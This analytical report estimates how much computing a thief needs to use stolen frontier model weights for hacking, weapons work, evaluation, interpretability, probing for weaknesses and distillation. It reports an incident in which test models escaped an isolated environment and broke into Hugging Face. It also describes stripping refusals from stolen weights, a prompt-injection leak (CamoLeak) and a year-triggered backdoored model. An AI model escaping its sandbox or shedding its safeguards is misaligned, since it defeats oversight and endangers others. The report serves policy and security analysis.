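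An incident in July 2026 seems to have involved more agents than the Chinese campaign. OpenAI was running models with reduced safeguards in what it thought was an isolated test environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Three B300 servers could run 700 sessions of V4 Pro, but 700 sessions of Kimi K3 at the speed NVIDIA measured would need almost 90 GB300 servers. Nobody knows how many of the agents were necessary for the break-in. If most were, even a single intrusion might be too much for a small fleet running a large model at full speed.

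### Lohn on the motive for theft

Lohn told the US-China commission in April 2026 that China's reasons to steal American AI had been limited until recently, but that this was changing because leading models were starting to give a tactical advantage, above all in cybersecurity. One sign was that the security company XBow had found more flaws than any human on a public leaderboard in 2025, and another was Anthropic's Mythos model. Lohn argued that because Anthropic had not released Mythos for general use, a Chinese agency would have to steal it to find out what it could do. The US government added to that motive in June, when it required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two most advanced models.

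A hacking unit can benefit from the model on its own, so tactical advantage is a separate reason for theft from the economic ones behind the deployment-scale argument. Lohn also pointed out that the AI companies hold lists of thousands of unfixed flaws. A thief who copied one of these lists could use it without any AI chips, and might prefer it to the weights.

Lohn said that AI could greatly increase China's ability to break into networks and the number of targets it could pursue, but that this risk was still "more hypothetical than realized". The 2025 campaign fits this description, since the hackers used ordinary tools and broke into only a few of their 30 targets. Lohn thought the campaign mattered mainly because the AI could try many approaches. Organisations rely on several layers of defence, each of which may have holes, and an attacker who keeps probing is more likely to find a way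 through all of them.

A server that can support more than 200 sessions already allows a great deal of probing. More chips would provide the tokens for more, but extra probing of a single target soon becomes easy to notice.

Later evidence supports both halves of Lohn's judgement. The Hugging Face break-in was a real intrusion in which no human hacker chose each step. But Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in August, found that basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords accounted for most successful intrusions. A hacker who can get in with a default password gains little from a stolen frontier model, except perhaps the ability to try more targets. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic by November and identified only two that attackers had exploited. That count can't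 include flaws that a spy agency found and kept secret.

### Whether defenders get there first

Defenders have the same models and far more chips than a thief with ten servers. If they use those extra chips to find and fix flaws first, the thief's searches will turn up little of use. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, as they eventually did from earlier automatic tools for finding flaws, but they also expect a difficult period before then.

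Anthropic has been testing this idea since April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes a ledger that tracks what happens to them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in early September. By 2 November, according to VulnCheck, findings had risen by nearly 12,000 to 37,966, and fixes had risen by 15 to 217.

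The comparison is a little unfair, because no outside expert has checked most of the 37,966 candidates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had told the software's maintainers about 5,087. Maintainers can't repair a flaw they haven't heard of, so it makes more sense to compare the fixes with this last number. They had fixed about 4% of those flaws.

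EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a higher patched count at the end of November, 629 of the same 5,087, or about 12%. Because the total hadn't changed, part of the increase may come from a different way of counting fixes rather than from a month of repairs.

The ledger also leaves out some of the defenders' successes because it covers only open-source software. Flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products don't appear (Cornelißen 2026, *Glasswing*). Anthropic's repair of more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems suggests that a rich company can move quickly when it controls the code and employs the people who fix it. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects are in a much worse position, and they also have to deal with mistaken reports. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers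 of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they judged that the flaws described were not vulnerabilities.

As a rough calculation, suppose a thief finds ten flaws, each with the same independent chance of having already been fixed. If defenders have fixed 12% of such flaws, about nine of the ten should still be open. Defenders would need to have fixed about 93% for there to be even a 50% chance that all ten are closed.

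Maintainers probably fix the most dangerous flaws first. A stolen copy of the defenders' model would also tend to find the same flaws the defenders did, so each repair removes something the thief was likely to find. But these points help defenders only once the flaws are repaired, and so far too few have been. More chips would let defenders find another 12,000 candidate flaws but wouldn't give volunteers more time to deal with them. AI can write many of the fixes, but people still have to test and accept them.

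A fix protects nobody until people install it, which Lohn regards as the hard part. Some machines can't easily be shut down for an update, and updates sometimes crash the machines they are meant to protect. Meanwhile, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. The model picked out 40 that looked useful to an attacker, and more than half of its attempts to write a working attack succeeded. If each attempt cost as much as the two attacks in the table, ten GB300 servers could make 16 to 32 attempts a day. Defenders who find and publish more flaws therefore also give a small unit more flaws to exploit, at least until users install updates faster than they do now.

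Replacing broken cryptography takes even longer. HAWK is the best case for defenders, because Anthropic found the weakness before anyone depended on the scheme. Fixing the cryptography in the December announcement requires the whole internet to change standards, and even the two companies that found the weaknesses need until some time in 2027 to finish their part.

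## Weapons designers consulting a model without safeguards

Consulting a stolen model on weapons design takes fewer tokens than almost any other serious use of it, because the designer has to think of each question and read each answer, whereas a hacking unit can leave its agents running overnight. The designer asks about a calculation, a puzzling test result or a manufacturing problem, and then decides what to do with the reply.

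Suppose a state weapons laboratory gives a stolen model to 20 experts, who each ask 100 questions a day. If an average answer takes 20,000 output tokens, most of them reasoning, the laboratory uses 40 million tokens a day. That is about 3% of what one of DeepSeek's decode servers generated in a day in 2025, or 45 minutes of output. Larger models are slower, and the experts will ask most of their questions during working hours, so the table also shows how many servers are needed to generate all 40 million tokens in eight hours.

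| Server and model | Servers, spread over 24 hours | Servers, within eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 2025 decode server, R1 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 8 Rubins, Kimi K3 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 8 B300s, V4 Pro | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 8 GB300s, Kimi K3 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 8 H200s, V4 Pro | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Every case in the table needs at most ten servers. Reading documents would add little to that load. If each question came with 50,000 tokens of new documents, the laboratory would send the model 100 million tokens a day, about 4% of what one of DeepSeek's prefill servers could process.

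The assumptions about use are also generous. A hundred questions in an eight-hour day is about one every five minutes. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 77 novices with free use of the leading models in a laboratory averaged 23 prompts a day. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, while each expert in the example uses two million a day.

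A small fleet of ten GB300 servers running Kimi K3 can write about 320 million tokens a day. Ordinary questions would take 40 million of those, and the laboratory could use the rest to give one harder question a day 14,000 times the usual number of tokens. It is doubtful that the answer would be much better, since extra tokens help most when a computer can check the result.

### A frontier model at Los Alamos

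One state weapons laboratory already runs a frontier model on its own isolated machines, with the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Researchers from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

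Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes how OpenAI's representatives, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. The laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network that year, and by late August Venado was running o3 there for national security research, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The network is not connected to the wider internet. Scientists type questions to the model at their desks, much as they would with any chatbot.

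A thief would have nearly the same arrangement, with a file of weights, some hardware and no link to the developer. The main difference is that OpenAI wanted the installation to work and could presumably help with the software.

The laboratory didn't say in its announcement what share of Venado's chips runs o3, so it is hard to tell how much hardware the model needs. Venado has 2,560 chips that each pair an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator, and 920 that have no accelerator. (Vox's figure of 3,480 counts both.) The machine also does other work, such as simulating how weapons behave under stress. An entire small fleet would amount to about 3% of Venado's accelerators.

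Demand for the model was overwhelming from the start, according to Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos. The weapons laboratory had thousands of accelerators and still wanted more, but this supports premise 1 of the deployment-scale argument less than it first appears to, because Venado's users are spread across three large institutions and many fields. OpenAI puts the number of scientists at all the US national laboratories at about 15,000. If each scientist asked 20 questions a day, at 20,000 tokens per question, they would use six billion tokens a day. That would take five of DeepSeek's decode servers or nearly 190 GB300 servers running Kimi K3.

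A state might well run short of chips if it wanted to make all its government scientists more productive. For help with one weapon, it could give access to the model to the 20 people whose questions mattered most, since the 15,000th user would probably add much less to that weapon than the 20th.

Officials describe the uses only in broad terms. In the Los Alamos announcement, the acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, listed analysing diagnostic data, improving the design of experiments and running facilities better. The laboratory added research on how plutonium ages. Staff told Vox they hoped AI would make weapon components cheaper and safer to manufacture, and Grider hoped it would take over writing code.

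The most concrete result so far is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that NNSA (2026) announced in June. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* explains that the vehicle's instruments measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. Engineers designed the vehicle with AI on Venado and on El Capitan, Livermore's supercomputer, and 3D-printed it. NNSA says it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing.

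NNSA's current head says the AI used in Aires Tide was a commercial frontier model running on classified computers with no outside connection (Williams, 2026, *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*). But NNSA is advertising its own programme, and it gives no separate figures for the AI, the supercomputers and the 3D printing. An instrument carrier is also much simpler to design than a warhead. Aires Tide is decent evidence that weapons engineers find a frontier model useful even without an outside connection, but it is weak evidence of how much the model helps.

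### Removing the safeguards

Besides training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a developer usually runs separate programs, called classifiers, that scan conversations and block some of them. The classifiers are not part of the model's weights, so a thief who copies only the weights does not get them.

The trained refusals come with the weights, but removing them costs very little compared with training the model. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* also says that an adversary with the weights can run a model without restrictions and modify it for malicious purposes.

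The Los Alamos model had guardrails too, but OpenAI's customer could negotiate over them. Williams writes that the laboratories' licence came with guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), published after The Intercept sued for the records, reports that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Even a friendly government finds refusals a nuisance and has to ask the company to reduce them, which a thief would not need to do.

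How much a thief gains from a model without safeguards depends on how well the safeguards worked, and those on 2025 models seem not to have worked very well. The Law Reform Institute asked public models from four leading US developers about several kinds of military equipment, without trying to trick them. Every model produced information in at least one category that an expert thought US law would probably restrict, according to Just Security. Nobody built anything to check whether the information was correct. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards.

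Developers have since become more careful. Bengio and colleagues note that several released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. By September 2026, Anthropic was letting only vetted people and organisations use Mythos 5.1 directly, while the public got Fable 5.1 with additional biological safeguards. These restrictions probably make theft more attractive to a weapons programme. When public models answered almost anything, stolen weights offered mainly secrecy. As public models refuse more, stolen weights also offer more help that customers cannot get.

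### What novices gained in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether models help people do dangerous laboratory work comes from a trial by Hong and colleagues. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped biology laboratory. The participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together imitated producing a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet without AI.

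The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes fairly close to testing what beginners could do with a stolen model of that generation.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

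That range is wide because so few people finished. Before the trial, its designers assumed that 19% would complete the core tasks without a model and 40% with one. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It can't rule out a moderate benefit, but a very large benefit from those models looks unlikely. Even if models had made success 2.62 times as likely, about five in six participants would still have failed the core tasks, despite working in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked.

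Among participants with models, the number of tokens used per session did not predict success at growing cells, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a benefit from heavier use. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show how to handle equipment.

Novices did far better with models when the work stayed on a computer, so a beginner with a model can do well on written biology problems and still fail in the lab. Across eight sets of biology problems, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models alone often beat the novices using them.

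We can't infer much from this about the 20 experts in the weapons laboratory, because the trial's participants were beginners. Models in the trial often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and the beginners couldn't tell. Those using a model ordered materials sooner than the other group but chose the right ones no more often. An expert would catch many such mistakes, ask better questions and already have the practical skill that the beginners lacked. But an expert would also already know much of the information a model could provide. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and Hong and colleagues did not test it.

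They also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Participants had only four hours of instruction in using models, and two in five never showed a model a photograph of their work. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, and any model a thief would want to steal now is much more capable.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Later evidence comes mostly from developers testing their own models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the job of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

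Anthropic's assessments of its models rose during 2026. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model), says the model probably crossed the lower threshold and could save even experts substantial time. *Section 2*, another summary of the card, reports that two specialists in defence against chemical weapons found the model a useful aid that produced no new insights.

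Anthropic again treated Mythos 5 as above the lower threshold and below the higher one, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. In September, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 the same way, again with some uncertainty about the higher threshold.

The statement about Mythos 5 without safeguards is the most relevant here because it describes almost exactly what a state would have after stealing the weights. It is also more credible because it goes against Anthropic's interest in selling the model, though a company can also benefit from making its product sound powerful. Treating a model as above the lower threshold is partly a precaution. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 in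 this way.

The verdict on the higher threshold depends heavily on human opinion. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, outside reviewers note that most of the case for Mythos 5.1 rests on sessions in which people, some of them experts, tried to get dangerous help from the model. These testers concluded that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a good sense of how far to trust its own advice. The most recent automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of was from May.

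A model can fall short of CB-2 and still be very useful to a state. The threshold is whether the model can replace a rare expert, but a state laboratory that already employs such experts only needs the model to make them faster. If it saved each of the 20 experts a quarter of their time, the laboratory would gain the equivalent of five experts from perhaps four servers, and adding more servers would not improve the model's answers.

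### Materials, tests and simulation codes

A model can explain a process to weapons designers, but it can't supply the factories or controlled materials they also need. According to Vox, most of the Manhattan Project was the industrial effort to produce uranium and plutonium in Tennessee and Washington State. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and its stock in their trial, so participants didn't have to acquire them and had an easier task than a real group would.

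A model also can't remove the time that testing takes. Aires Tide was quick to design, but NNSA still had to drop it twice from 32,000 feet. The 20 experts in the example would receive about 10,000 answers in a five-day week. If their laboratory could run ten experiments that week, nearly all of those answers would have to be easy to check on paper or unimportant.

This limits the value of extra chips, as an example with invented but reasonable numbers illustrates. Williams says that warheads take years to develop. Suppose a programme lasts ten years, including two of design and analysis, and a stolen model makes that part seven times faster, the figure NNSA claims for Aires Tide as a whole. With a small fleet of copies, the programme would then finish about 21 months early. Unlimited chips and an infinitely fast model would increase that to only 24 months.

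Nuclear designers also depend on simulation codes, large programs that predict how a device will behave. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and its laboratories use the records of those tests in simulations and to train AI. These codes and records don't come with a commercial model's weights. A thief who stole o3 from OpenAI would get the same file that went to Los Alamos in the briefcases, but not the data and programs already there.

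Those programs seem to account for much of what the American laboratories have achieved with AI. One of the Aires Tide engineers told AFCEA, a defence technology association, that they had connected the AI to their modelling and simulation tools so that it could try out designs itself. At Livermore, an open-weight model was good enough for a similar job. According to NEI Magazine, researchers trained it further on the manuals of one of the laboratory's own codes. It then turned a sketch and a request in plain English into thousands of simulations, and found a new target design for fusion experiments.

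The token counts above leave out the computing needed for simulations, which can run on machines as large as El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers in the world. If a model can propose a thousand variations in an afternoon, a country without a large computer may be unable to simulate them at that pace. Export controls could slow that country's weapons programme by keeping it from getting such a computer, whether or not it had stolen a model.

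### State programmes and small groups

A state with an established weapons programme has the materials, laboratories, computer codes and people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. It can use a frontier model productively from the first day, and ten servers cost little compared with the rest of its budget. But it also has the least to learn. It gains mainly a fast, always available assistant that its staff can use on classified papers without sending them to an American company.

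A state with a younger programme might gain more. It may have money, buildings and competent scientists but lack a few specialists, whom it can't easily hire abroad without attracting attention. Just Security warns of future models serving as an "on-demand technical consultant" that can refine designs and solve problems as they come up. No published test measures how well a model fills such a gap in a real programme. Anthropic judges that its models can't yet replace rare experts, which suggests that they fill it only partly. A lack of test data would remain a problem however good the model became.

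Williams argues that nobody can simply tell an AI to design a nuclear weapon and expect anything useful. This is surely right for small groups without a state behind them, because they have no way to get the material. Chemical and biological weapons are the greater worry with such groups, since they don't require industry on the scale that nuclear weapons do. The evidence on how much AI would help with them is mixed. The 2025 models gave novices at most a moderate advantage in laboratory work, while Anthropic believes its 2026 models could meaningfully help people with basic training.

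Once such a group had a machine that could run the model, chips would hardly limit its use. If five people each asked 23 questions a day, the average in the trial, and each answer took 20,000 tokens, they would use about 2.3 million tokens a day. An H200 server running V4 Pro can generate eight times that. The group would have to buy or borrow a whole server to hold the weights, or two for a model the size of Kimi K3, but most of that capacity would go unused.

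Getting the weights would be harder. A small group is much less likely than a state to break into a leading AI company, so it would probably depend on someone else stealing them. A state that stole a model for its own laboratory would have little reason to share it, but its copy could leak. The people who received it could ask questions without a developer watching, but they would still have to learn the laboratory work.

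## Studying the stolen model itself

A thief can also study the model itself, whereas the uses so far apply it to something else, such as a target's messages, a network or a weapon. They can measure what it can do, examine its internals and design, look for weaknesses in the version that the victim still runs, and use it to write training data for their own models. A few running copies are enough for all of this, but training a large new model on the data takes more computing power.

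### Measuring what the model can do

An intelligence service may want to know what a rival's best model can do even if it never uses the model for anything else. Developers publish test scores, but seldom for the tasks a foreign military cares about, and their safeguards would block many such tests on an ordinary account. If the developer hasn't released the model, as Lohn noted, the service can't test it through an account.

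Standard tests of a model need little computing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes tests in which R1 answered each question between 4 and 64 times, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. DeepSeek averaged the results to reduce the effect of chance. A set of 500 mathematics problems with 16 answers each comes to 8,000 answers, or 262 million tokens if every answer ran to the limit. One of DeepSeek's decode servers could generate that many tokens in five hours, and eight GB300s running Kimi K3 could do so in eight days. The actual total would be lower. If the answers averaged 6,100 tokens, like the mathematical examples in DeepSeek's training data, the GB300s would need a day and a half.

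Tests of agents use more tokens, but most of them are repeated input. AISI's ten attempts to get Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated network could use at most a billion tokens in total. A B300 server running V4 Pro could process that many in about half an hour.

More attempts make the measurement more precise, but with diminishing returns. If a model succeeds with probability *p* and the tester makes *n* attempts, the typical error in the measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a true rate of 30%, the error is about 14 percentage points with ten attempts, 5 points with 100 and 1.4 points with 1,000. Few decisions would depend on the difference between 30% and 33%, so extra chips soon add little.

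The thief's bigger problem is knowing whether the score is right. A model's score depends partly on the tools and instructions used with it, which the thief may not have stolen, so the victim may be getting better results from the same weights. Some test questions may also have been in the training data, which could inflate the score. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that might have overlapped with test questions, but acknowledged that its method couldn't catch paraphrases. A thief who has only the weights can't search the training data, so writing new questions would work better.

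### What the weights reveal about the design

Leading developers also have design secrets, which could help a thief build models as well as run one. In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call these secrets "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems cheaper or better. They note that a model's weights can reveal some of the insights used to build it, but don't list which ones. The table sorts some of their examples by whether the insight leaves a trace in the weights file.

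| Design secret | What the weights show | Where the rest stays |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, experts and type of attention | most of it | the code that runs the model |
| Rounding of the weights for serving | the final number format | engineers' tests of what each format costs in quality |
| Choice and cleaning of training data | a few passages the model can repeat | the data and the programs that filter it |
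| Training method and settings | very little | training code and logs |
| How to divide computing between model size and data | the final size only | records of smaller experiments |
| Training on human feedback | the resulting behaviour | code, raters' instructions and staff |
| Tools, prompts and serving software | almost nothing | product code |
| Ideas that failed | nothing | documents and memories |

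Reading the design takes almost no computing. The file normally contains thousands of named blocks of numbers, and an ordinary computer can list their names and dimensions. An engineer can usually work out from these how many layers the model has, how wide they are, and whether it uses a mixture of experts. The dimensions don't fully determine the order of the calculations, so the engineer may have to guess some steps and run the model to check. This can be slow, but it takes little computing because a wrong guess usually produces nonsense and is easy to notice.

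Researchers can also record the model's internal activations as it processes text. Suppose it represents each token with 7,000 numbers in each of 61 layers, at two bytes per number. Recording all of them takes about 0.85 megabytes per token, or 850 terabytes for a billion tokens. At DeepSeek's 2025 rate, a prefill server could process a billion new tokens in under nine hours, so disk space would be a bigger problem than chips. Recording a single layer for the same tokens takes 14 terabytes.

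A method that needs more computation trains an extra network to separate a layer's numbers into features that people can interpret. With a million features, the network would have about 14 billion weights. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. If a server with eight H800s performs 3.2 quadrillion operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, it could train on a billion tokens in about seven hours per layer and cover all 61 layers in less than three weeks.

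Studying the model this way would not recover the developer's training recipe. The model's features might show how it represents a chemical or a lie, but not which data or training settings produced that representation. Much of the recipe is in people's heads, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in a casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who consistently treated human sources as the biggest threat to design secrets.

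The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is an example of theft by that route. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), prosecutors charged Ding in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies based in China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and imposed a 12-month sentence. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. Ding had founded a company in Shanghai and claimed it could replicate Google's AI infrastructure, and a thief could not have learned how to do that from a weights file.

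### How much a design secret is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. The saving from *t* months of such progress is therefore a factor of

*2^(t/8)*

Twelve months of discoveries at a leading company cut the computing needed to train an equally good model by a factor of about 2.8, which the RAND team rounds to three. A thief who learned everything the company had discovered in the last year could therefore train such a model with about 35% of the computing. One trick that cuts the computing needed by a fifth equals between two and three months of this progress.

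Secrets lose their value at the same pace. If everyone else keeps improving at the average rate, they will match a one-year lead within a year, even without the stolen idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some secrets give an advantage for weeks and others for years. Their estimate stops in 2023, before reasoning models, so the current rate may be different.

A design secret makes each chip more productive, so it is worth more to someone with more chips. A year's worth of secrets is equivalent to 146 extra accelerators for a thief who has 80, and 36,600 extra for one who has 20,000. Premise 1 of the deployment-scale argument, that value grows with the volume of use, is almost exactly right here. To match the 2,048 accelerators that DeepSeek used for V3, the owner of 80 would need secrets that make each chip about 26 times as productive, which is a little over three years' worth.

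Even a thief with many chips would have trouble keeping up using stolen secrets alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. A thief whose computing supply stayed constant would fall behind by that factor each year, and a year of stolen progress would offset only about eight months of that growth.

The RAND team similarly contrasts stolen weights with stolen training methods. Weights give a thief a working model immediately, whereas a training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. The team's example of what better methods can achieve is DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests despite using about a tenth as much computing or less. But DeepSeek was not a small operation, since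 analysts the team cites put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A small group might do better to sell what it learned to someone with a training cluster.

### Weaknesses in the version the victim still uses

If the victim keeps using the model, the thief has a private copy to practise on. A ministry might use the model to sort incoming documents, a software company to check code for flaws, and an intelligence service to pick out important messages. The thief could test the copy to find kinds of input that the model consistently misjudges or overlooks.

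Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text it reads as part of its work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe CamoLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used prompt injection to make GitHub's AI assistant leak source code and secret keys from other people's private repositories. The researchers did this without the model's weights, but a stolen copy would let an attacker test ideas without alerting anyone and see how each attempt changed the model's internal calculations.

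Suppose a thief looks for weaknesses in the model by trying a million inputs, and the model writes 2,000 tokens in response to each. One of DeepSeek's decode servers would generate those two billion tokens in a day and a half, and ten GB300 servers running Kimi K3 would take about six days. Many tests would need only a yes or no, which takes far less time. A larger search wouldn't add much value because, as with a flaw in ordinary software, one weakness that works reliably may be all the thief needs until somebody fixes it.

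A technique that works on the stolen copy may fail on the victim's live system. The victim may have added classifiers and instructions that aren't in the weights, restricted what an agent can do, or moved to a newer model. The thief can try the few most promising techniques on the live system, but the victim may notice.

The stolen copy may also have weaknesses that the thief needs to find. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment with a model that inserted security flaws into its code when its instructions gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. A developer who feared theft could in principle plant a similar trigger, and the thief might never think of the right test. More servers would help only a little, because the number of possible triggers is practically unlimited.

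### Writing training data

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A thief who already has the teacher's weights might still want a student, because a smaller model is cheaper to run and a company can sell a model of its own design more safely than one that investigators could recognise as stolen.

DeepSeek trained six smaller open-weight models this way, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. The 804,745 training examples, mostly mathematics and code, averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion. One of DeepSeek's decode servers could generate that many tokens in a little over three days. Even at 8,000 tokens per example, the total would be 6.4 billion, which would take five days.

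But DeepSeek had to generate more text than it kept. For each reasoning question, it sampled several answers, kept only the correct ones, and discarded those that mixed languages or were hard to read. It reports that creating the data took 5,000 H800-hours, which is 26 days on one server and would cost $10,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumes. If the chips spent all that time writing at the usual decode rate, they produced about 33 billion tokens and DeepSeek kept one in eight. The true number is probably lower, because the work also included having V3 judge some answers. (DeepSeek also reused some of V3's earlier training data for the examples that didn't involve reasoning.)

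| Server and model | 4.3 billion tokens on one server | 33 billion tokens on ten servers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 2025 decode server, R1 | 3 days | 3 days |
| 8 Rubins, Kimi K3 | 5 days | 4 days |
| 8 B300s, V4 Pro | 3 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks |
| 8 GB300s, Kimi K3 | 4 to 5 months | 3 to 4 months |
| 8 H200s, V4 Pro | 7 to 8 months | 6 months |

The B300 and H200 rates come from tests with very long inputs. Exam questions are short, so these servers would probably generate the data faster than those rates. A small fleet can therefore produce a training set like DeepSeek's in a few days to a few months. The thief needs to produce it only once and can then use it to train any number of student models.

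A small fleet can train the smaller students too. DeepSeek went through the data two or three times. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so three passes over the data with a 32-billion-parameter student would take a server with eight H800s about nine days. The 70-billion-parameter student would take 20 server-days, spread over at least two servers because training needs several times as much memory as running a model.

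According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that its distilled students did better than small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems. The comparison is DeepSeek's own, but it suggests that a good teacher model can save a small laboratory a lot of trial and error.

### Where a small fleet stops being enough

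Memory is one limit on training a stolen model. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips have to store the corrections to each weight as well as the weight itself. A model of R1's size would need about 11 TB, or five B300 servers. V4 Pro would need about 26 TB, slightly more than ten B300 servers have, and Kimi K3 would need about 45 TB, or 20 servers. Methods that leave most of the weights unchanged and train a small added set need much less memory, so a thief could use them to make modest changes to a very large model.

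Time is a much stricter limit on building a large model from scratch. Turning DeepSeek's base model, V3, into R1 took 512 H800s about 12 days, including work on an experimental version called R1-Zero. Work on the training data brought the total to 147,000 chip-hours, which would take 80 chips two and a half months if they had enough memory. Training the base model took far more computing. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, which at $2 per chip-hour is 2.8 million chip-hours, or four years for 80 chips.

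A current frontier model would take far longer to train. If a developer spent $200 million on chip time at the same price, 80 chips would need more than 140 years to do the same work. Distillation doesn't avoid this work, because the 4.3 billion tokens improved models already trained on far more text. A thief who wants a large successor of their own design has to start from somebody else's base model or train one, which takes a cluster that chip controls can realistically keep the thief from getting.

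Under the halving estimate, the boundary gradually moves. If that rate has held since DeepSeek released V3 at the end of 2024, training a model as good as V3 now takes an eighth as much computing, or about six months on 80 chips of the same kind. That would be an impressive project for a small group, but the model would be two years out of date.

### The accusations of September 2026

Chinese companies have allegedly been distilling American models on a large scale without stealing any weights. The fullest version of the accusation is a September 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at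 least late 2024, in millions of exchanges, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

According to the agencies, the companies bought access through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When one route stopped working, software switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers in case an American developer was deliberately making them worse.

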